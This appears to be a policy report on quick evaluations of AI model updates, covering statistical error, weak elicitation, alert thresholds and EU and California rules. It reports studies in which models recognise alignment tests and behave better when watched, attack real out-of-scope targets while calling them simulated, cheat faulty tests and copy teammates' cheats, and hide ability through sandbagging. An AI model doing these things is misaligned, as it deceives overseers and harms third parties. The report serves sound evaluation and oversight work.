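Most published benchmark results come without the information needed for these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety reports also vary in whether they include this information. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology results, while the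 reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave none for their versions of the same test.

Published intervals can also be too narrow. In Messing's studies of safety ratings and political texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judges, prompts and other parts of the setup. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the test setups are documented and match.

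The US standards agency, NIST, wants evaluators to state what an uncertainty interval covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were sampled, so two models may differ clearly on one benchmark without a clear difference in general ability. A light-touch evaluation usually needs to estimate accuracy on the wider population, because a malicious user won't ask the exact questions in the test.

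The calculations are now fairly easy. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does them from a table of item-by-item results. Readers who have only a published score and the number of questions can get a rough answer from Wang's rule of thumb. For a score of about 40% on 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than 7 points could easily be noise.

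## When a low score is wrong

Light-touch evaluations reassure people mainly through low scores. Asking more questions makes a score more precise, but it can still be far below what the model could score with more time or better tools. A low score can also mean that the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well, or that the danger appears only in long tasks or in groups of agents.

### Weak elicitation

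A typical quick test gives the model a plain prompt, one attempt and a small token budget. A determined attacker would give it much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, has measured how much difference this makes.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models larger token budgets than published evaluations usually allow and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The table gives the average gains.

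| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
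| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap because repeated answers also use tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. This is fair when the user is a hacker who can see whether an exploit works, but less fair when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

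The larger budgets made little difference on the two software benchmarks because their usual budgets are already large. A quick test limited to 1 million tokens would miss much more of a model's capability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

AISI found a bigger effect on cyber tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours.

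Developers can save money by limiting the token budget. At $2 per million tokens read, an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens costs about $5, and one that uses 50 million costs about $100. One attempt at each of the 71 cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost up to about $360 with the smaller budget and $7,100 with the larger one.

Even reports on full assessments don't always state how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports from 2025. Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks, and OpenAI allowed 12. The reports from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention elicitation methods.

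### Refusals counted as inability

A model that refuses to answer a biology question usually gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of the questions and answers 50% of the rest correctly, for a score of 45%. The new version refuses 30% and answers 62% of the rest correctly, so it scores lower, at about 43%, even though it is more accurate on the questions it answers.

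Evaluators can report refusals separately from wrong answers, but this only partly solves the problem. If the model refuses the most dangerous questions and these are also the hardest, a score of 62% on the questions it answers overstates its overall ability. It is better to test a version of the model trained not to refuse.

That option may not be open to outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a public model can hide its abilities. They suggest that for a minor update, outside evaluators may need only "black-box" access, where they can send requests and read replies but can't examine the model's internals. Such access can still include a version of the model without refusals, as well as the model's written reasoning, which helps evaluators distinguish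 refusal from inability.

### Models that recognise a test

A low score can be falsely reassuring if the model suspects that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because it may then behave better than usual. A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated, for example that a website it visits is a copy. This doesn't make a low score falsely reassuring, because a model that concludes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use.

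In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study from October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether each model tried to attack outsiders' software that was not part of the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models held back.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main stated reason for holding back |
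|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

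Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. Neither figure is an exact recognition rate, because a model may not write down every suspicion and the question itself may prompt one. The newer Claude models recognised the test much more often than Mythos 5, both unprompted and when asked.

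Some models also often suspected that they were in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. In separate tests for sabotage of safety research, AISI found that every model it examined could reliably tell the test scenarios from real usage when asked.

A model can appear to behave better only because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it does not recognise that it is being tested, and in none of the runs where it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 9.8% of runs. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 60% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in only 4%, and a light-touch evaluation would wrongly record a large improvement.

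Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the newer Claude models' lower attack rates. But on the same simple assumptions, with Mythos 5 recognising 2% of tests, Opus 5 would have to recognise about 98% of them for recognition alone to bring its attack rate down to 1%. That is possible if models often recognise tests without writing it down, but better alignment may still account for some of the difference.

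These doubts make good behaviour weak evidence in a propensity test, but bad behaviour is stronger evidence, even if the model has said its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such bad behaviour as an important sign of an alignment failure, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use. In the incident that prompted their study, Mythos 5 called a real person simulated.

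A questionnaire about what a model would do can miss the problem completely. The researchers recreated that incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Five of the six other models tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

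### Long tasks

The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with how long the task would take a person. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A test with a budget of 1 million tokens per task will therefore cut the model off on many tasks of an hour or more, even if it could have finished them with more tokens. For example, The Last Ones, an AISI exercise in attacking a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

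Models keep doing better on tasks like this as they use more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks and found no plateau.

A model's behaviour can also change during a long task. As the work went on in the recreated incident, Mythos 5 claimed more often that its target was simulated, although the evidence did not support the claim. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. An automated audit of 30 turns may end before such a change appears.

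### Groups of agents

Most quick tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this sharing affects cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so no correct solution could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

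Of the agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, the share of agents that cheated after seeing one fell to 34%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and did not mark any work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

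Cheating spread less readily to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate of cheating was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is strong evidence for this task, but 84 honest runs can't rule out a low rate of cheating. Vaid cites earlier work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

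A provider can test for much of this without running a large network. It can give a single agent a shared record containing one accepted cheat, then check whether the agent cheats more often than it does with an empty record. In Vaid's experiments, the accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Luna's starting figure was 44% instead of 7% because the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A low score in a quick propensity test can therefore depend heavily on how the task is worded.

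### Adding a safety margin

The simplest response to an understated score is to assume that the model is more capable than the score suggests. OpenAI treats the result of one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. It says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had.

The right size for the margin is hard to choose. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, a 5-point margin would have been more than enough to account for the larger budget on SWE-Bench Pro, but less than half the margin needed on FrontierMath. A margin large enough for every test would raise many false alarms.

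A margin on a capability score also doesn't account for a model recognizing that it is being tested or behaving differently in a group. If a test finds cheating in 7% of runs but the rate in a team is 94%, no reasonable margin would cover the difference.

### A small amount of fine-tuning

If evaluators suspect that a model is refusing or holding back, they can train a copy of it on a few correct answers and test it again. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this a strong method and the most widely used one for recovering hidden ability.

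Researchers test such methods on models they have instructed or trained to underperform. In one common design, called password locking, the model answers correctly only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Success on these models is encouraging but doesn't prove the method would work on a model that learned to hold back by itself.

Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, which would make its earlier score look more misleading than it was. Evaluators can check for this by training the reference model on the same examples. If both versions improve by 10 points, the training doesn't explain any difference between them.

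The method needs correct answers to train on, which may not exist for the hardest tasks, and it can't make up for a token budget that is too small. It is also a poor fit for propensity tests, because the extra training may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In a light-touch evaluation, it makes most sense after a surprisingly low capability score.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript can show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, refused, ran out of tokens or hit a software fault. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking low scores for refusals and deliberate underperformance before comparing models. Evaluators can find a common problem by reading a sample of the transcripts. If 10% of failures are refusals, a random sample of 30 failed runs has a 96% chance of containing at least one refusal.

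Transcripts can also reveal differences between models with identical scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both attempted no attacks in the AISI exercises, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 reasoned mainly that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Later models that are better at overcoming obstacles may therefore not repeat GPT-5.5's score of zero. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively.

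This evidence depends on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out the real cause of its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on such reasoning and had no clear way to verify it. Although a transcript that mentions a test is a good reason to distrust a low score, the absence of any mention is only weak reassurance that the score is right.

### Calibrating against the last full assessment

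A provider that has fully assessed a reference model can estimate how far its quick test understates ability. Suppose the reference model scored 35 on the quick test at the last full assessment and 52 on the full test, where evaluators gave it better tools and more attempts. The new version scores 41 on the quick test. If the 17-point gap is the same, its full score would be 41 + 17 = 58, which is 2 points below the limit of 60.

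This estimate has two sources of error, the old full score and the comparison between the two quick scores. If the old full score has a standard error of 2.5 points and the comparison has one of 3.1, as in the earlier paired test with 200 questions, the combined standard error is √(2.5² + 3.1²), or about 4 points. One standard error either side of 58 gives a range of 54 to 62. The full score has about a 31% chance of being above the limit of 60, so the provider can't rule out that the new version has crossed it, even though the quick score is 19 points below the limit.

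The gap between a model's score on a quick test and its score with a large budget may also have changed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A quick test with a fixed budget could therefore underestimate each new version by more than the last. The table shows how the estimate depends on the provider's assumptions.

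| Assumption about the new version | Gap | Implied full score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap a quarter smaller | 12.75 points | 54 |
| Same gap in points | 17 points | 58 |
| Same ratio of full score to quick score | 19.9 points | 61 |
| Gap a quarter larger | 21.25 points | 62 |

One earlier pair of scores is not enough to tell whether the gap in points or the ratio between the scores stays the same from one version to the next. Both assumptions fit the old results perfectly, but they put the new version on opposite sides of the limit.

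The quick test itself can provide a clue at no extra cost if the provider has recorded how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the end of the budget:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

The slope is the number of points a model gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as weak growth. If the reference model scored 34 points at half the budget and 35 at the end, its slope was about 3. If the new version went from 38 to 41, its slope is about 10. The new version was gaining more from extra tokens when the test stopped, so its gap has probably grown. But the slope in a short test depends on few tasks, and the score may level off soon after the cut-off.

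A more direct check is to rerun some of the quick test's tasks with the full assessment's budget and tools. If the model then solves an additional 17% of the tasks and still solves all those it solved before, rerunning 20 tasks would measure the gap with a standard error of about 8 points, and rerunning 80 would reduce that to about 4. At $100 per attempt, those checks would cost $2,000 and $8,000. With 20 tasks, evaluators could detect that the gap had doubled, but not the 2-point increase needed to reach the limit.

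AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs but lists this as an open question. Even an accurate prediction would share any flaws in the full assessment. If that assessment tested only single agents, or used scenarios that the model recognised, calibrating the quick test against it would not correct either problem.

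## Deciding whether a full assessment is needed

Suppose a developer estimates from a quick test that a new version would score about 58 on the full test, give or take 4 points, and the limit is 60. The developer can release the update, test it further or start a full assessment. Staff who choose only after seeing the score may be tempted by whichever option takes the least work, so some developers decide in advance which results will lead them to investigate further.

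### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls such a result an alert threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, which resemble the Code's risk tiers. Each one describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm without safeguards. The alert threshold is lower, and reaching it indicates that a model might reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks, but these have no alert thresholds.

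Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The earlier calculation for spacing tests used the same reasoning to set the alarm at 54 when the limit was 60. Google DeepMind's framework gives no such numbers, and its thresholds can be based on expert judgement as well as scores.

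When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with help from internal and external experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are still acceptable, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was a poor guess, but a company under pressure to release could also do it to dismiss a valid warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

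*Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for an August release, describes one such decision. In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some experts got accurate and usable information from the model for every step of two harmful scenarios. The company judged that this reached the alert threshold. It still placed the model below the critical level for two reasons that an automated quiz could not have shown: average scores were modest, and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

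An alert threshold becomes less useful once every new model exceeds it, because it no longer separates updates that need a closer look from those that don't. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached it in 2026, but none of them reached the critical level. When this happens, the company has to test each update further or set a second threshold closer to the critical level.

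### From automated tests to experts

OpenAI also starts with screening tests that take few resources to run on many models. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, before deployment it runs "scalable evaluations" that approximate the abilities in each risk tier. It decides in advance what level of performance would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, though performing at that level does not show that the model has reached it.

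OpenAI then checks the results against other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, consultations with specialists, and expensive tests by outside organisations. It makes a final "holistic judgment" based on all this evidence and on how reliable the tests were. OpenAI can therefore discount a high score from a faulty test, but outsiders can't tell from the published rules what decision a given score would lead to.

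### A two-stage example

A provider can estimate how much assessment time this kind of screening saves and how many tier crossings it misses. Suppose 5 of 100 updates cross a risk tier. The provider's quick test catches 90% of the crossings, or 4.5 on average, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 95 updates, or 19. The provider then carries out an average of 23.5 full assessments instead of 100 and misses 0.5 crossings. At 20 business days each, the full assessments take 470 days instead of 2,000.

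If the quick test catches only half of the crossings, the provider misses 2.5 of them, five times as many. The number of full assessments falls only slightly, from 23.5 to 21.5, so the provider can't tell from its workload that it is missing more crossings. About 3.2% of the updates the test clears have crossed a tier (2.5 of 78.5), which is only a little better than the 5% the provider would get by clearing updates at random.

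The provider could respond by setting a lower alarm threshold, or by adding a short specialist check between the quick test and the full assessment. The table compares these options using invented figures. The specialist check takes five business days and sends 95% of the real crossings and 30% of the false alarms that reach it on to the full assessment.

| Screening method | Full assessments | Evaluation days after the quick test | Crossings missed |
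|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 23.5 | 470 | 0.5 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 20% | 21.5 | 430 | 2.5 |
| Lower alarm: catches 98%, wrongly flags 40% | 42.9 | 858 | 0.1 |
| First method plus a specialist check | 10.0 | 317 | 0.7 |

Compared with the first method, the lower alarm triggers about 19 more full assessments and catches 0.4 more crossings, or roughly 49 more assessments for each extra crossing caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed crossing could do. It may well be worthwhile for a tier that involves mass-casualty weapons.

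The averages also don't show some of the risk. Even with the better test, the chance of missing at least one of the five crossings is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if the misses are independent. They may not be, because a test with too small a token budget could miss all five for the same reason. The example also assumes that a full assessment never misses a crossing. If it misses one in ten, the provider using the first method misses nearly 1 crossing on average instead of 0.5.

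The share of crossings that the quick test catches is the hardest number to obtain, because the provider normally doesn't fully assess updates that the test clears. The provider could fully assess a few of these updates, chosen at random, but with the weaker test, ten such checks would have only about a 28% chance of finding a missed crossing. It could also run the quick test on older models that full assessments have already placed above a tier, though it may have only a few of these.

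### When the Code requires a new full assessment

A provider that has signed the Code can't rely only on its own thresholds. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory must update its Model Report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

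- A condition has come about that the provider itself listed in the Model Report as one that would defeat its case.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
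- New developments have undermined the earlier tests' validity outside the test setting, materially improved the best evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The provider can use the first of these to give its quick tests legal weight. If it states in the Model Report that its case would no longer hold for any version scoring above 54 on a certain test, a score of 55 is a ground for a full assessment. Without such a condition, the provider has to argue about whether a change is "material", a word the Code doesn't define.

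A full assessment can also become necessary when the model hasn't changed. For example, if researchers show that the model is much better at hacking with a larger token budget than it was in the original tests, the old result may no longer support the decision to release it. A provider that only tests after changing a model could miss this.

The deadline depends on why the assessment is necessary. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. For example, if a new mode with ten times the inference compute is a material change, the provider must assess it before launch, even if the weights are the same. If the reason is something else, such as an incident, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The model can stay on the market in the meantime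 unless its risks have become unacceptable.

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for their most capable models on the market, and the update has to reflect a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
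- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an already accepted model for every systemic risk identified.

These exceptions apply only to the six-month update. A provider whose model has caused a serious incident must still do a new assessment, even if a successor will arrive in three weeks.

The AI Office normally receives an updated report within five business days of the provider's final approval. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report justifying its decision. The extension applies only to the report, so the provider must still assess a deliberate change before the release.

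### What counts as similarly safe

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider do less for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The provider can claim this for one risk and not another. For example, a version trained on more computer code might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The comparison is between individual versions, so both an update to an existing model and a separately named model can qualify.

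A safe reference model has to meet three requirements. First, the provider must have completed a full assessment, accepted the risks and sent the AI Office a Model Report, unless the model was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, but for another company's model the provider would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

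Under the exception for older models, a reference model need not have had a full assessment under the Code, so providers do not have to reassess old models just to use them for comparison. The exception mainly helps with small or cheap models, since the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than anything on the market in July 2025.

The new version then has to meet three conditions:

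1. The provider does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm in question.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on "light-weight benchmarks" of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

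The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. A non-inferiority test suits the second condition.

Despite their similar names, light-weight benchmarks and lighter-touch evaluations have to meet different standards. Lighter-touch evaluations are exempt from Appendix 3, but light-weight benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and providers must run them under Measure 3.2, which applies Appendix 3. A rough overnight test can therefore suggest that a version is similar to its reference model, but it doesn't establish that the version is exempt from a full assessment. The Code does not explain how far a light-weight benchmark can satisfy Appendix 3's demanding rules on elicitation.

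If a version qualifies, the provider can skip four things:

- tests by independent outside evaluators during the full assessment;
- free access for outside evaluators after release;
- the six-month report update, if the version qualifies for every identified risk;
- the public summary of the Model Report.

The exemption does not remove the full assessment itself, and the provider still has to send a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

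If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it had skipped. For example, if a reference model turns out to have helped with a serious cyberattack, versions that relied on it for cyber risk could keep their exemptions for up to six months. But the Code's definition of a "similar model" includes reference models, so the incident could also be grounds for reassessing those versions within a reasonable time under Measure 7.6.

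### How small changes add up

Suppose a fully assessed model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability, and each of the next ten updates scores one point more than the last. If the provider treats a rise of up to 2 points as minor and compares each update with its predecessor, all ten count as minor. The tenth scores 60, ten points above the only fully assessed version.

If the provider instead compares each update with the last fully assessed version, the first two pass and the third, at 53, does not. The provider can't claim the exemption for the third update and has to assess it with outside evaluators. If it accepts the risks, that version becomes the new reference. The sixth and ninth updates then also exceed the margin. The total rise is still ten points, but the provider has carried out three full assessments, each of which measures the model against the risk tiers and not just against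 its predecessor.

The Code mostly requires the second approach, because a reference must have completed the full assessment process or predate the Code. But a provider could argue that a version that used the exemption has also "completed" the process, only with some parts missing, and can therefore serve as a reference. That would allow the ten small steps again. The Code does not explicitly settle this, but Appendix 2 elsewhere distinguishes full compliance from "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process, which suggests that a version with parts missing should not count.

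Even with a fixed reference, the provider needs a test that can detect the rise. The earlier paired test with 200 questions reliably detects only changes of about 9 points or more. A provider that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would probably clear the third update, and might not notice the rise until several updates later. If the provider instead had to show that any rise was small, 200 questions would be too few to clear even the first update, so it would have to use more.

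### How developers treat minor releases

Google DeepMind's 2026 releases show both approaches to a minor update. After a round of post-training, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, looking at what they built it from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The company's framework requires a new full assessment if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could materially undermine its case for accepting the risks.

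The company applied this rule to several Flash models, its faster and cheaper line. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the reference was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had undergone a full evaluation in February. The company fully evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash in August and then used it as the reference for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The dates in the table come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when each card was published or last updated.

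| Model | Card date in 2026 | Assessment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | Full evaluation; above the alert threshold for cyber only |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Comparison with 3.1 Pro, plus extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Comparison with 3.1 Pro, plus extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Full evaluation; above the alert thresholds for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
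| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Comparison with 3.7 Flash |

The company avoided the problem of accumulating small changes by comparing 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro rather than with the less thoroughly tested 3.5 Flash. It also did more than compare scores when it knew that earlier models had reached the cyber alert threshold.

Some of the card's conclusions are hard to check, however. Google DeepMind reported that 3.6 Flash showed no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the areas its framework covers. One of those areas is machine learning research. The score on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, rose from 42.6% to 63.9%, and the score on DeepSWE, which tests long software tasks, rose from 12% to 49%. These benchmarks don't directly measure the framework's critical levels, which require much more independent work, so the company may have been right. But the card gives no scores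 from tests closer to those levels.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in February, but 3.7 Flash was above it in its full evaluation in August. The newer model may have gained the ability in its latest round of training, an earlier Flash version may already have had it, or the company's tests may have improved. The model cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mention extra testing only for cyber, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The company found no model above a critical level, but it might have noticed the rise earlier if it had tested those two versions more fully.

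Gemini 3.8 Flash had the least room for error because its reference model had already reached two alert thresholds, so a modest rise in capability could have mattered more than it would have for a model far below them. In its card, Google DeepMind reports no material increase in the relevant areas, but it does not mention extra tests for this version, although it did for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. It also reports a 5.4-point rise in unsafe answers on an automated multilingual test. The company calls this a slight regression and says that its staff found the flagged answers to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The test covers general content rules, so the result is not evidence that the model gives more help with weapons, but it shows that safeguards can change when the relevant capabilities reportedly have not.

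xAI has handled smaller releases by running existing tests again. For xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it reused the refusal test it had introduced for Grok 4, which covers requests for help with serious crimes such as hacking and making weapons. Reusing a test produces a new result for the new model, whereas Google DeepMind partly relied on the old model's result. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported separate assessments of weapons, cyber and manipulation risks for a release with multi-agent abilities. That was a sensible occasion for wider testing, since tests of a single agent can miss how agents behave together.

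In 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. According to the same article, Google said at the time that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model. Google DeepMind partly addresses this concern in its 2026 cards by explaining why it did or did not evaluate each Flash version in full.

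A small change in a version number is not evidence of a small change in the model. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 14.9% on Terminal-bench 3.0, a test of general agent abilities, compared with 5.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The size of a change also depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a company's version 3.0, which people already use, scored 30% on a hacking test. Version 3.1 would have scored 90%, but the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the released model scored 80%. That is 10 points lower than it would have scored without the removal, but 50 points higher than version 3.0.

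### California's "substantially modified" test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a similar idea to transparency reports. A developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

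The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change counts as substantial. Each company can choose a test that suits its models, but it can also choose a vague one. As with numerical trigger points, a precise test exposes the company to more legal risk than a vague one.

The two laws can lead to different results for the same update. A version that qualifies as similarly safe in the EU needs no public summary of its Model Report there, but California may still require a public report if the version counts as substantially modified under the developer's own criteria. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's default threshold. An update to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could fall under the Code but not the California law.

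For later versions, Google DeepMind asks whether it has made a "substantial modification", which is California's term, and whether the change could materially undermine its case for accepting the risks, which is the wording of Measure 7.6. Using one decision for both laws saves work, but a mistake could then affect both the assessment and the publication.

### Matching outside access to the size of an update

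For updates that do need outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues propose giving them more access when the change is larger. They describe three levels.

| Size of change | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Send requests and read replies and written reasoning; use training snapshots and versions without refusals or safety filters | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, basic facts about internal tests, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
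| Significant jump in capability | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Also the detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
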